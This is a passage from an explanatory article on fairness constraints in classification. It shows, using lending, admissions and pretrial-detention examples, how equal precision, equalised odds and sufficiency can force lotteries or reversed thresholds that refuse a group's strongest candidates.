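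For statistical parity, they confirmed that ordinary thresholds are best at every level of fairness, from no constraint to full equality. They illustrated this with two invented groups, trying about four million combinations of ordinary and reversed thresholds. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) treats the case in which the law allows a gap up to a certain size. If the unconstrained rule's gap is already within the limit, the decision maker can keep that rule.

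Theorem 7 guarantees that at least one optimal rule does not cherry-pick, but other optimal rules may. For example, a bank whose only goal is to reach 50 repaid loans in expectation could satisfy statistical parity by lending to a random half of each group in the lending example, and by its own measure it would do as well as with thresholds. This cannot happen if the measure rises with every improvement in η or ρ, as the bank's usual profit does. The slide would then improve on any rule that cherry-picks, so such a rule could not be optimal.

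### When the bank does not know the true scores

A real bank has only estimates of the scores. If the estimates rank people in the wrong order, a threshold will accept weaker applicants and refuse stronger ones, even if nobody intends it. Hardt and colleagues bound the loss that errors in the estimates can add under equal opportunity and equalised odds. Let d be the largest difference, at any cut-off and in either group, between the true or false positive rates of the estimated score and those of the true score. If no wrong decision has a loss greater than 1, the best fair rule built on the estimates has an expected loss at most 2√2·d above the true optimum. When d is one percentage point, the extra loss is at most about 0.028 per person. The bound limits the average loss, which can be small even when some people are badly misranked.

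Working out what the best compromise between utility and fairness would be takes less information. Wilms and Heitz point out that this compromise depends only on how many people in each group have each score. The bank could estimate that distribution without knowing each applicant's score, though it would need those scores to choose its borrowers.

Favier and Calders warn that scores can also hide cherry-picking. A model trained to produce scores that meet a fairness criterion may rank weaker members of a group above stronger ones. A bank that applies a threshold to these scores appears to respect the order within each group, because nobody sees the true scores.

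### When the bank cannot use group membership

Separate thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's group and to be allowed to use it, which the law may forbid. Menon and Williamson worked out the best rule for a decision maker who does not have this information. For a penalty on the difference in acceptance rates between men and women, it accepts a person with features x if

p(x) > c + λ(g(x) − m).

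Here c is the cut-off without a fairness penalty, g(x) is the probability that someone with features x is a man, m is the share of men among all applicants, and λ is the weight given to fairness, which is positive if the aim is to accept fewer men and more women. The cut-off now varies from person to person. For equal opportunity, the cut-off also varies, but the correction multiplies the score instead of shifting the cut-off.

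This can break the order within a group, even under statistical parity. Let c and m be 0.5 and λ be 0.2. One woman scores 0.55 and has a record typical of male applicants, so g(x) is 0.9. Her cut-off is 0.58, so the bank refuses her. Another woman scores 0.45 and has a record typical of women, with g(x) at 0.1. Her cut-off is 0.42, so she gets the loan. If the bank could use sex directly, the cut-off would be 0.4 for all women and 0.6 for all men, and it would accept both women. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) also arrives at cut-offs that differ from person to person, for constraints that involve several traits.

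The problem shrinks when other features predict a person's group almost perfectly, because g(x) is then close to 0 or 1 for everyone. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which an algorithm without access to group membership still learned to apply a different threshold to each group.

### Finding the rule

None of these theorems guarantees that a particular training method will find the optimal rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give two examples of methods that can miss it. Feldman and colleagues proposed achieving statistical parity by converting data into percentiles within each group. Converting the risk scores this way leads to the optimal rule, but converting the individual attributes that go into them does not. Kamiran and colleagues' method for conditional statistical parity changes some of the decisions among people with similar records. It misses the optimum even when it starts from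 the best unconstrained rule.

Methods that build fairness into training often replace the fairness measure with a smoother substitute that is easier to optimise. Menon and Williamson point out that a model can do well on the substitute and still be unfair by the original measure. They propose estimating the scores first and choosing the cut-offs afterwards, so that a decision maker can change the balance between accuracy and fairness without retraining the model. Favier and Calders also recommend training a well-calibrated model first and addressing fairness in a later step.

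## Why can a demand for equal precision lead to refusing the best candidates?

Once the law fixes the precision a bank must have in a group, the bank's profit from that group depends only on how many people it accepts. If the required precision is lower than the group's average score, the bank makes the most loans by turning away the applicants most likely to repay.

### Precision and profit

Let k be the required precision. Accepting someone with score p earns (G + L)(p − t) in expectation, where G is the gain from a success, L the loss from a failure and t the break-even score. If the bank accepts n people from the group, their average score must be k, so together they earn

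(G + L)(k − t)n.

Dividing by G + L and by the size of the group gives a simpler formula, in which utility per head is (k − t) times the share of the group accepted.

Baumann and colleagues prove a lemma that all selections with the same precision and the same number of people are worth the same, whatever the individual scores. Under statistical parity, the bank could always gain by replacing a weak borrower with a stronger one from the same group. When precision must equal k, that swap pushes it above k, and the bank has to bring it back down with another swap that loses exactly as much.

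The bank therefore only has to decide how many people to accept. If k is below t, as in the college example, each loan loses money on average and the bank wants to make as few as possible. If k is above t, as in the examples before that one, each loan makes money on average and the bank wants to make as many as possible.

### Targets below the base rate

A threshold rule rejects the lowest-scoring people in a group, which can only raise the average score of those it accepts, so its precision never falls below the group's base rate. A bank that has to reach a precision below the base rate must cherry-pick.

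In the lending example, suppose a public scheme obliges the bank to lend to everyone in group B, where the base rate is 0.4. Equal precision then requires a precision of 0.4 in group A, where the base rate is 0.6. Group A has 40 people with a score of 0.9, 35 with 0.6, five with 0.2 and 20 with 0.1. Lending to all 100 would produce 60 repayments, 20 more than a precision of 0.4 allows.

The bank has to remove this surplus while refusing as few people as it can. Refusing someone with a score of 0.9 removes 0.5 of it (0.9 − 0.4), and refusing someone with 0.6 removes only 0.2. Refusing people with 0.2 or 0.1 makes the surplus larger. The bank therefore refuses the fewest people by refusing all 40 of the best applicants and lending to the other 60, of whom 24 would repay. This earns the bank 60. If it first refused the 35 people with a score of 0.6, it would still have to refuse 26 of those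 with 0.9, and the remaining 39 loans would earn 39.

Theorem 3 of Baumann and colleagues gives the general rule when lending at precision k is profitable. The bank should accept everyone above some cut-off if k is above the group's base rate, and everyone below some cut-off (a reversed threshold) if k is below it. The proof of the second part uses the lowest possible precision for a selection of n people, which is the average of the n lowest scores in the group. This average rises with n until it reaches the base rate. The bank can therefore add people from the lowest score up until the average equals k. Any larger selection would have a precision above k, whoever was in it.

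The theorem also has a geometric reading in the plane that Favier and Calders use, where η is the share of the group correctly refused and ρ the share correctly accepted. For a group with base rate b, the rules with precision k lie on the line

ρ = k/(1 − k) · (1 − b − η).

All these lines start at the corner where the bank accepts nobody. The line for k = b is the diagonal to the corner where the bank accepts everyone, and all threshold rules lie on or above it. If k is below b, the line is flatter and runs below the diagonal. To make more loans, the bank moves along this line away from the starting corner. The line leaves the region of possible rules at the lower left edge, where the reversed thresholds are.

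### An example with two groups

The law usually requires equal precision without setting its level, so the bank also chooses k. The sizes of the groups then matter.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 in a large group and between 0.2 and 1 in a small group, so the base rates are 0.4 and 0.6. The bank's gains and losses are the same as before, so without a constraint it would use a cut-off of 0.3 for everyone. Precision would then be 0.55 in the large group and 0.65 in the small one.

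In the large group, a cut-off of c gives an average accepted score of (c + 0.8)/2. To reach precision k the bank sets c = 2k − 0.8, which accepts a share 2 − 2.5k of the group. In the small group there are two cases:

- if k is 0.6 or more, the bank accepts everyone above 2k − 1, a share of 2.5 − 2.5k;
- if k is below 0.6, it accepts everyone below 2k − 0.2, a share of 2.5k − 0.5.

At k = 0.6, both formulas give 1, so the bank accepts everyone in the small group. If k is higher or lower, the bank refuses some of them.

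Let the large group be r times the size of the small one. For k below 0.6, total utility per member of the small group is

10(k − 0.3) · [r(2 − 2.5k) + 2.5k − 0.5].

Setting the derivative to zero gives k = (0.55r − 0.25)/(r − 1), which is below 0.6 only if r is greater than 7. For r between 1 and 7, the optimum is k = 0.6. The bank then accepts everyone in the small group, including people with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, on whom it expects to lose money. It also raises the cut-off for the large group from 0.3 to 0.4.

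With a large group 20 times the size of the small one, the bank does better with a reversed threshold:

| Rule | Precision | Large group: accepts scores | Small group: accepts scores | Utility from large group | Utility from small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.55 and 0.65 | above 0.3 | above 0.3 | 31.25 | 3.06 | 34.31 |
| Best rule without cherry-picking | 0.6 | above 0.4 | all | 30.00 | 3.00 | 33.00 |
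| Best rule | 0.566 | above 0.332 | below 0.932 | 31.13 | 2.43 | 33.56 |

The best rule refuses 8.6 per cent of the small group, all of whom have at least a 93 per cent chance of repaying, yet lends to others in that group who have a 20 per cent chance. The bank loses 0.57 on the small group compared with accepting everyone in it, but it can then lower the cut-off for the large group from 0.4 to 0.332, which brings in 1.13. Cherry-picking saves the bank more than two fifths of what the constraint would otherwise cost it.

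The bank refuses more of the best candidates as the groups become more unequal in size. It turns away 4.2 per cent of the small group when the large group is 10 times the size, and 11.7 per cent when it is 100 times the size. The share approaches 12.5 per cent as the common precision approaches 0.55, the value the bank would choose for the large group alone.

Forbidding the reversed threshold might not help the small group. If the large group is more than 48 times the size of the small one, a bank restricted to ordinary thresholds earns more by lending to nobody in the small group than by raising the cut-off for the large group to 0.4. Precision is undefined for a group in which nobody is accepted, so whether this satisfies equal precision depends on how the criterion is defined. Baumann and colleagues rule it out by requiring at least one accepted person in each group.

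The bank cherry-picks here because the small group has the higher base rate. If the small group had the scores between 0 and 0.8 and a very large group had those between 0.2 and 1, the common precision would be close to 0.65. The bank could reach that precision in the small group with a cut-off of about 0.5, so it would not cherry-pick, but the small group would face a much stricter cut-off than the 0.3 it faced without the constraint. Precision also differs between groups in real credit data. Benger and Ligett report that the best unconstrained rule on American FICO credit scores has a precision of 0.91 for white applicants and 0.79 for black applicants. To equalize the two with thresholds, a lender would have to raise the cut-off for black applicants, lower it for white applicants, or do both.

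### When thresholds are enough

*Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives a condition that rules out cherry-picking. If every group's precision under the best unconstrained rule is at least as high as the highest base rate of any group, then every optimal rule under equal precision uses thresholds.

The original lending example meets this condition, because precision at the common cut-off was 0.76 in group A and 0.66 in group B, both above the higher base rate of 0.6. The best rule under equal precision has a precision of 0.66 in both groups and a total utility of 501.4, compared with 525 without the constraint. It leaves group B's 50 loans unchanged. In group A, the bank lowers precision by also lending to all five people with a score of 0.2 and about nine of those with a score of 0.1. It expects to lose money on each of these extra loans,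 but it still makes them in score order.

In the example with evenly spread scores, the condition fails because the large group's precision of 0.55 is below the small group's base rate of 0.6. Zeng and colleagues prove that when the condition fails for two groups, and one further technical requirement holds, a large enough majority makes every optimal rule cherry-pick. Their proof keeps the majority's best cut-off and matches its precision in the minority with a reversed threshold. This adds a loss for each member of the minority, whereas any pair of ordinary thresholds adds a loss for each member of the majority, so the reversed threshold has the smaller total loss when the majority is large enough.

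The theorem's threshold for relative group size is very cautious. For evenly spread scores, it guarantees cherry-picking only when the large group is more than 640 times the size of the small one, but the switch to cherry-picking actually happens at seven times.

The condition always holds if no group's base rate is above the break-even score, because everyone the unconstrained rule accepts has a score of at least t. Zeng and colleagues therefore expect it to hold where failures are expensive, as in lending, or where there are few places for many applicants, as in hiring and university admissions. The break-even score in the examples is low. If it were 0.9, the bank would have no reason to cherry-pick in either group. But a high break-even score does not guarantee that the condition holds, because base rates may be high too if most loan applicants are good risks.

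When the condition holds, requiring equal precision can also reduce accuracy only slightly. In one of the paper's simulations, with base rates of 0.2 and 0.6, accuracy fell from 78.1 to 77.8 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues also checked the condition on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with attributes such as "big nose" or "bangs". They treated men and women as the groups and each attribute as the outcome. After they excluded attributes that were very rare or nearly universal in either sex, 27 remained, and only "young" failed the condition. This is weak evidence about how often the problem arises in lending or hiring, because nobody allocates anything by these attributes. When the condition fails, the theorem no longer rules out cherry-picking by the best rule, but the rule does not necessarily cherry-pick.

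### Simulated borrowers

Baumann and colleagues applied their theorem to three invented populations of borrowers, using the same gains and losses. They drew the scores from Beta distributions, which here have a single peak between 0 and 1. Group 1 has the higher base rate in all three.

| Population | Relative size of groups 0 and 1 | Base rates | Precision at a common cut-off of 0.3 | Best rule for group 0 | Best rule for group 1 | Common precision |
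|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | 0.58 and 0.60 | 0.65 and 0.63 | above 0.27 | above 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Equal | 0.39 and 0.60 | 0.51 and 0.63 | above 0.44 | above 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 20,000 and 2,000 people | 0.39 and 0.60 | 0.51 and 0.63 | above 0.37 | below 0.84 | 0.56 |

In population 1, the constraint works as its supporters might hope, slightly lowering the cut-off for the group with the lower base rate. In population 2, the bank instead raises that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.44 and accepts almost everyone in the other group. Baumann and colleagues think the second result is likely in practice, because when the groups' distributions have similar shapes, the group with the lower base rate will usually have lower precision at a common cut-off.

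Population 3 has the same score distributions as population 2, but group 1 is a tenth of the size of group 0. Raising the cut-off for group 0 therefore costs the bank much more, relative to any change it makes in group 1. The common precision falls to 0.56, which is below group 1's base rate, so the bank lends to everyone in that group except those with a score above 0.84. The distributions imply that this rule excludes about 12 per cent of group 1 and yields an expected profit of about 31,400, compared with 30,500 for the best pair of ordinary thresholds and 34,000 without the constraint.

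These populations show that the effect does not depend on strange distributions or tiny minorities. But they are only three cases, all with the same low break-even score, so they don't show how common the effect is.

### Defendants in Florida

Baumann and colleagues then trained their own model on the data that ProPublica collected about COMPAS, with an accuracy of 69 per cent, and asked which defendants a judge should detain. Precision here is the share of detained defendants who would have reoffended. The base rate of reoffending is 0.40 for white defendants and 0.49 for non-white defendants.

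They gave each correct decision a value of 1 and tried three sets of penalties for mistakes. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for white defendants.

| Penalty for detaining someone who would not reoffend | Penalty for releasing someone who would | Unconstrained cut-off | Precision at that cut-off | Cut-offs under equal precision | Common precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 and 0.68 | 0.52 and 0.49 | 0.67 |
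| 10 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.84 and 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.42 and 0.50 | 0.27 and 0.05 | 0.49 |

All six cut-offs under equal precision are ordinary thresholds, so the judge never cherry-picks. When wrongful detention carries the heavy penalty, the two groups already have the same precision and the constraint changes almost nothing. When wrongful release carries the heavy penalty, the constraint has a large effect. The judge detains nearly all non-white defendants, including those with a risk as low as 5 per cent, while releasing white defendants with a risk of up to 27 per cent.

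This last case comes close to a reversed threshold. The common precision of 0.49 matches the base rate of non-white defendants, which is the lowest precision an ordinary threshold can give for that group. Without the constraint, the judge would choose a precision of 0.42 for white defendants. If white defendants made up more of the total, the best common precision would move towards 0.42, and the judge could reach it among non-white defendants only by releasing the most dangerous. Baumann and colleagues say in a footnote that this would happen if the non-white group were much smaller. Their conclusion that equal precision can make it optimal to release the defendants most likely to reoffend rests on the theorem, since no such rule appeared in the data.

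Cherry-picking also harms different people in the pretrial setting than in lending. It would benefit the highest-risk defendants and harm lower-risk defendants who stayed in jail while others in their group went free.

Baumann returned to these results in a doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). In the abstract, Baumann writes that constraints meant to improve fairness can leave some subgroups significantly worse off, and questions whether such constraints are appropriate.

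### Equal false omission rates

A similar problem arises when the law's requirement applies to the people a bank refuses. An ordinary threshold refuses the lowest-scoring people in a group, so their average score (the false omission rate) cannot exceed the group's base rate. Baumann and colleagues show that if a bank must reach a higher rate, and gains from refusing people at that average score, it should refuse everyone above a cut-off and accept everyone below it.

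The earlier example shows this if we replace every score p with 1 − p and swap the bank's gain and loss. The bank now gains 3 from a repaid loan and loses 7 on a default, so it breaks even at a score of 0.7. The large group has scores between 0.2 and 1, and the small group, a twentieth of its size, has scores between 0 and 0.8. If false omission rates must be equal, the best rule refuses everyone in the small group except the 8.6 per cent with the lowest scores, all below 0.07. Lending to these people raises the average score of the group's refused members to 0.434, the same as in the large group. This time the weaker group suffers, because its only members who get loans are those almost certain to default.

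Requiring equal precision and equal false omission rates at once, which is sufficiency, makes errors within a group even harder to avoid.

### The college example

The law in the college story treats high precision as a sign of a strict standard. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) considers a similar argument about parole. If released prisoners from a protected group reoffend less often than others, the parole board may have been stricter with that group and could correct this by releasing more of its members. Apart from this argument, Chen, Hooker and Leben find equal precision of little use as a fairness criterion. In their model, the decision maker can identify who is qualified, so precision is 1 in both groups unless the decision maker selects more people than are qualified.

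Chen and colleagues assume that a decision maker selects people within a group in order of how much they would benefit, and see no reason to use any other order. A demand for equal precision can give the decision maker such a reason, though it serves the decision maker's interests rather than the candidates'.

Favier and Calders work out the college's reasons with the same formula as the bank's. They fix precision for men at k, so precision for the women admitted must also be k, and the utility of admitting them is (k − t) times the share of women admitted. In the example with 100 women, k is 0.75. The table gives each plan's total utility, in units of G + L, for two break-even scores.

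| Plan | Women admitted | Utility if t = 0.7 | Utility if t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cut-off to 0.6 | 80 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Keep the best 40 and add eight with a score of 0 | 48 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| Admit no women | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If t is 0.7, the college should lower the cut-off, as the model's developer suggested. If t is 0.8, any plan that admits women at a precision of 0.75 results in a loss, which grows with the number admitted. The staff's plan to admit eight applicants who are certain to drop out is then better than lowering the cut-off, but admitting no women is better than either.

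So this utility makes cherry-picking better than the honest alternative, but it makes it the best choice only if the college has to keep the 40 women it already admits. Favier and Calders acknowledge this, and prove in a more general theorem that other measures of performance could make a cherry-picking rule the best one.

The case depends on t being above k, which would never happen at a college that judged men and women by the same standard. If the college used the same t for men, it would admit only men with scores of at least t, so precision for men would also be at least t. With t = 0.8 and a precision of 0.75 for men, the college loses on the average man it admits and would do better to admit fewer men.

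To justify holding precision for men fixed, Favier and Calders suppose that men vastly outnumber women, so that moving away from the best rule for men would lose far more utility than changing the rule for women. That explains why the college would leave the men's rule alone, but not why that rule has a precision below t. For that, the college must either value men and women differently or have a rule for men that it did not choose using this utility. In the story, it values them differently, since it counts the extra work only when the students are women.

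A college with a single standard could still cherry-pick, for the same reason as the bank. Suppose t is 0.4 for everyone and the best rule for men has a precision of 0.5, which the college will not change because men far outnumber women. The women's base rate is 0.6, so no threshold can bring their precision down to 0.5. To match the men's precision, the college would refuse 25 of the 40 women with a score of 0.9 and admit the other 75 women, including all 20 who are certain to drop out.

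## Which fairness constraints force errors inside a group?

A threshold rule has one cut-off per group, which the bank can usually set so that one statistic matches across groups. Equalised odds and sufficiency each require two statistics to match. Once the bank has settled its decisions for one group, either criterion fixes both the number of people it must accept from the other group, n, and the number of those expected to repay, s. A cut-off chosen to give the right n will also give the right s only by coincidence.

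### Equalised odds

The coincidence happens in the lending example. Suppose the bank lends to everyone in group A with a score of 0.9 and to 25 of the 35 people with 0.6. In group B it lends to everyone with 0.9 or 0.6 and to five of the 20 people with 0.2. Then 85 per cent of those who would repay get a loan in each group (51 of 60 and 34 of 40), as do 35 per cent of those who would default (14 of 40 and 21 of 60). Total utility is 490, the most the bank can earn under equalised odds. The bank has to choose among people with the same score, but it never rejects anyone in favour of a lower-scoring applicant from the same group.

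This works because the two groups' ROC curves happen to cross at that point. Hardt and colleagues note that a separate cut-off for each group can satisfy equalised odds only where the curves meet. They may meet only at the ends, where the bank accepts everyone or nobody, and a crossing elsewhere may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error. If one group's curve lies above the other's everywhere between the ends, the bank has to make worse decisions than it could about the group it can predict better.

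In a new example with two groups, C and D, group C has 400 applicants, 100 at each of the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, so half of them would repay. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts 80 per cent of those who would repay (160 of 200) and 20 per cent of those who would default (40 of 200). The bank knows less about group D, and its best rule for that group also accepts 20 per cent of those who would default, but only 60 per cent of those who would repay. If the bank keeps that rule and both rates must be equal across the groups, it has to accept 40 fewer people from group C who would repay, while still accepting 40 who would default.

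Hardt and colleagues show how to do this when the bank has only a yes-or-no prediction for each person. Let a be the share it accepts of the people with a "yes", and b the share it accepts of those with a "no". The two requirements are

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.6 for those who would repay, and

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2 for those who would default.

The solution is a = 0.733 and b = 0.067. The bank randomly refuses about 27 per cent of the people it would have accepted and randomly accepts about 7 per cent of those it would have refused, without benefiting anyone in group D.

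A bank that has scores can use a more limited lottery, only for applicants whose scores fall between two cut-offs. In group C, it can accept everyone with a score of 0.9, refuse everyone with 0.1, and give the rest a 30 per cent chance. The table compares both lotteries with a rule that puts some applicants in the wrong order.

| Loans in group C | Cut-off of 0.5 | Lottery on yes-or-no predictions | Lottery between two cut-offs | Reordering |
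|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 (100 people) | 100 | 73.3 | 100 | 60 |
| Score 0.7 (100 people) | 100 | 73.3 | 30 | 90 |
| Score 0.3 (100 people) | 0 | 6.7 | 30 | 10 |
| Score 0.1 (100 people) | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected to repay | 160 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Expected to default | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Expected pairs out of order | 0 | 3,289 | 2,100 | 4,100 |

The last three rules all match group D's error rates and earn the bank the same profit. Equalised odds determines how much worse the decisions about group C must become, but not which members of the group receive the worse decisions.

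According to Favier and Calders, Hardt and colleagues' result means that no rule can satisfy equalised odds without cherry-picking unless the ROC curves intersect. This leaves aside rules that accept everyone or nobody, and it assumes that the bank draws lots separately for each person. Suppose the bank instead draws once a year for the whole of group C, using the upper cut-off with 70 per cent probability and the lower one otherwise. In any given year it applies a plain threshold, so it meets Favier and Calders' definition of not cherry-picking. But group C's true positive rate is 45 per cent in strict years and 95 per cent in lenient ones. It equals group D's 60 per cent only on average, so an auditor who looked at a single year would find a violation.

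Hardt and colleagues estimated what equalised odds would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial and ethnic groups. The scores predicted default most accurately for white borrowers. A lender that breaks even when 82 per cent of borrowers do not default would keep 92.8 per cent of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80.2 per cent under equalised odds. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender had to choose randomly between two cut-offs and classify every group as poorly as the one it could predict least well. It also had to lend more conservatively, which made it slightly harder for creditworthy people in all groups to get a loan.

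*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it adjusted thresholds to equalise odds. The gap between groups shrank, but accuracy fell by about the same amount in every subgroup. The less predictable group can also lose, because the shared error rates need not be the best ones for either group. In the lending example, the bank's utility falls from 345 to 315 in group A and from 180 to 175 in group B.

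*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) still uses a lottery for this purpose. It first picks target error rates for each group, then reaches them by randomly mixing the original rule with one that ignores the applicants' data.

### Sufficiency

Under sufficiency, both precision, k, and the false omission rate, f, must match. A group's base rate b is an average of the two, weighted by the shares of people accepted and refused. If μ is the share accepted, then

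b = μk + (1 − μ)f, so μ = (b − f) / (k − f).

Choosing k and f therefore fixes the share of each group that the bank accepts. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a precision of 0.7 and a false omission rate of 0.2, the bank must accept 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second.

In the lending example, if the bank uses a cut-off to make 80 loans in group A, precision is 0.725. This is above the required precision, so the bank would have to choose slightly worse borrowers to lower it. If the bank uses a cut-off to make 40 loans in group B, precision is 0.675, which is too low. No other choice of 40 borrowers would give higher precision, so the bank cannot make 40 loans in group B and meet the requirement.

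The best combination the bank can reach is a precision of 0.66 and a false omission rate of 0.14. Group B then keeps the 50 loans it had without any constraint. If only precision had to be equal, the bank would make about 89.3 loans in group A, in score order, but the group's false omission rate would be only 0.10. To raise it to 0.14 without changing precision, the bank refuses just under 1 per cent of those borrowers at random. This leaves about 88.5 loans and lowers total utility from 501.4 to 498.5.

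Baumann and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that the best rule under sufficiency is unfair within all but one of the groups. For a given precision, each group has its own best threshold rule, and these rules generally have different false omission rates. One group can keep its threshold. In every other group, the rule has to accept a different number of people at the same precision, which no threshold can do. The exception is when the groups' best rules happen to have the same false omission rate at the same precision. In the lending example this occurs at a precision of 0.82, where the bank makes only 55 loans in group A and about 14 in group B. Total utility is then 356, so requiring thresholds would reduce the bank's utility far more than using a lottery that refuses fewer than one person on average.

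In the three simulated populations of borrowers, the decision rule had to abandon its threshold for the group with the higher base rate. Baumann and colleagues note that with different gains and losses, this can happen to the group with the lower base rate instead.

In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018), Canetti, Cohen and colleagues constructed a pair of groups for which no thresholds achieve sufficiency. Benger and Ligett later worked out the most accurate rule that achieves it when scores take a limited number of values. Their rule mixes a threshold with a coin toss that ignores the score. On FICO credit scores, it gives black and white applicants the same precision (0.91) and the same false omission rate (0.23), but lowers accuracy from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent. The rule for white applicants cannot be a threshold. On COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, the most accurate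 rule selects every black defendant with a score of at least 5 but needs a lottery for white defendants.

Adding groups makes sufficiency harder to satisfy, because all of them have to reach the same combination of k and f. Baumann and colleagues expect more unfairness within groups as a result. Benger and Ligett warn that there may be no combination every group can reach.

### Calibrated scores with one equal error rate

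A lottery can also change the scores themselves. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines whether scores can stay calibrated in each group while satisfying a form of equalised odds. It measures errors directly from the scores. The generalised false positive rate is the average score among people who do not have the outcome, and the generalised false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people who do.

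If scores are calibrated, a group's false negative rate equals (1 − b)/b times its false positive rate, where b is the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore cannot have both rates in common unless the scores predict perfectly. It may still be possible to equalise one of the two. Pleiss and colleagues assume that nobody can improve the scores of the group with more errors, so equalising a rate means making the other group's scores worse.

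They do this by withholding information. Each person in the better-predicted group has a probability α of receiving the group's base rate instead of their own score. The scores remain calibrated, because a random sample of the group has the outcome at the base rate. The right value of α is

α = (error rate in the other group − error rate in this group) / (error rate if everyone here got the base rate − error rate in this group).

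In the lending example, the average score of people who would default is 0.365 in group A and 0.273 in group B. Giving everyone in group B the base rate would raise group B's average to 0.4, so α = 0.092/0.127, or about 0.72. The bank would have to discard the scores of 72 per cent of group B and treat those people as having a 0.4 chance of repaying. With a cut-off of 0.3, all of them would get loans. With a cut-off of 0.5, all of them would be refused, including on average seven of the ten applicants with a score of 0.9.

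Equalising the false negative rate is impossible in the same example. The rate is 0.41 in group B and 0.24 in group A, and giving everyone in group A the base rate would raise that group's rate only to 0.40.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated scores can satisfy the constraint with fewer errors than this method does. They nevertheless call the method "fundamentally unsatisfactory", because it helps nobody in the other group and places the burden on people chosen at random. Another method might spread the burden more evenly within the group, but it would make at least as many errors.

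They tried the method on three datasets. In predictions of income, equalising false negative rates between men and women widened the gap in false positive rates. In predictions of heart disease, a weighted sum of the two error rates was already nearly equal for middle-aged and older adults, so little had to change. With COMPAS, equalising false positive rates was impossible, because even replacing every white defendant's score with the base rate would not have produced enough errors. The method is nonetheless available in AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness. Its information sheet in *BiMi Sheets* (2025) states that it works by sacrificing performance for one group.

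### Lotteries and reversed orders

All of these lotteries sometimes refuse a person and accept someone in the same group with a lower score. They therefore count as cherry-picking under Favier and Calders' definition when the bank draws separately for each person, and they also violate Baumann and colleagues' formula for within-group fairness. Unlike a reversed threshold, however, a lottery that respects the order never gives anyone a worse chance of acceptance than a lower-scoring applicant from the same group. The reordering rule in the table for group C does not respect the order, because people with a score of 0.9 have a 60 per cent chance and people with 0.7 have a 90 per cent chance.

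Baumann and colleagues' wording comes close to this weaker standard. Their formula compares actual decisions, but they explain it by saying that people with higher scores should have a higher *chance* of acceptance.

The two kinds of rule differ in the precision they can give a group. If a(p) never falls as the score rises, the people accepted are on average at least as likely to repay as the group as a whole, so precision is at least the base rate. Conversely, if a rule accepts n people with precision at or above the base rate, the bank can get the same n and s from a rule whose a(p) never falls. It can do this by mixing a threshold that accepts n people with a random draw of n people from the whole group.

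If the bank's rule is no worse than chance, its true positive rate is at least its false positive rate, so its precision is at least the group's base rate. Equalised odds therefore never requires such a rule to reverse the order. Sufficiency doesn't require a reversal either when precision is higher than the false omission rate. Withholding scores also respects the order if the bank then applies a cut-off, because applicants whose scores are withheld all get the same result. Equal precision does require a reversal when the target is below a group's base rate, because no lottery that respects the order can reach that target.

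A bank that has to satisfy equalised odds or sufficiency can therefore choose a lottery that respects the order and lose no profit, though this does not show that the lottery is fair. Neither criterion requires the bank to choose such a lottery, and an auditor who sees only the numbers of true and false positives and negatives cannot tell whether it did.

### Better data and looser constraints

The bank needs the lottery in group C because it predicts repayment poorly in group D. If better data raised group D's true positive rate from 60 to 70 per cent at the same false positive rate, the bank would have to refuse 13 per cent of the people in group C with a "yes", instead of 27 per cent. At 80 per cent it would need no lottery. Hardt and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. They also see equalised odds as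 a strong incentive to invest, because poor predictions for even a very small group worsen the decisions about everyone else.

*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an extreme example of what poor data can do. A decision maker receives a report on each person that is always right for one group and sometimes wrong for the other. The decision maker sees only the report, so it cannot run a lottery in one group alone. Any rule that uses the report therefore has different error rates in the two groups, so equalised odds allows only rules that ignore the report. Noise that affects both groups equally does not cause this problem, even if the average error is just as large.

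Allowing a small gap between groups can also make a lottery unnecessary. Suppose the law lets each error rate differ by up to six percentage points. The bank can then lend to everyone in group C with a score of 0.9 and to 60 of the people with 0.7. This accepts 66 per cent of those who would repay and 14 per cent of those who would default, which is within six points of group D's 60 and 20 per cent. The bank still has to choose among people with the same score, but it accepts no one with a score below 0.7. In the lending example, a tolerance of four points in the false omission rate would remove the need for a lottery under sufficiency.

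Closing the last part of a gap between groups can reduce accuracy the most. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) studied predictions of a quantity, rather than yes-or-no decisions, under a version of statistical parity. In one simulation, closing almost half of the gap reduced accuracy only about a quarter as much as closing all of it would have. For decision makers who cannot use lotteries, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes how to replace a randomised rule with a fixed one, which loses some accuracy or mildly violates the constraint.

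A small tolerance helps much less when scores must be calibrated and both generalised error rates must match. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that the difference in base rates times the average distance between scores and outcomes cannot exceed a weighted average of the two gaps in error rates. If base rates differ by 0.2 and the gaps may be at most 0.02, the average distance can be at most 0.1. The average distance in the lending example is about 0.3 in both groups, so the scores would have to be far more accurate to meet this limit.

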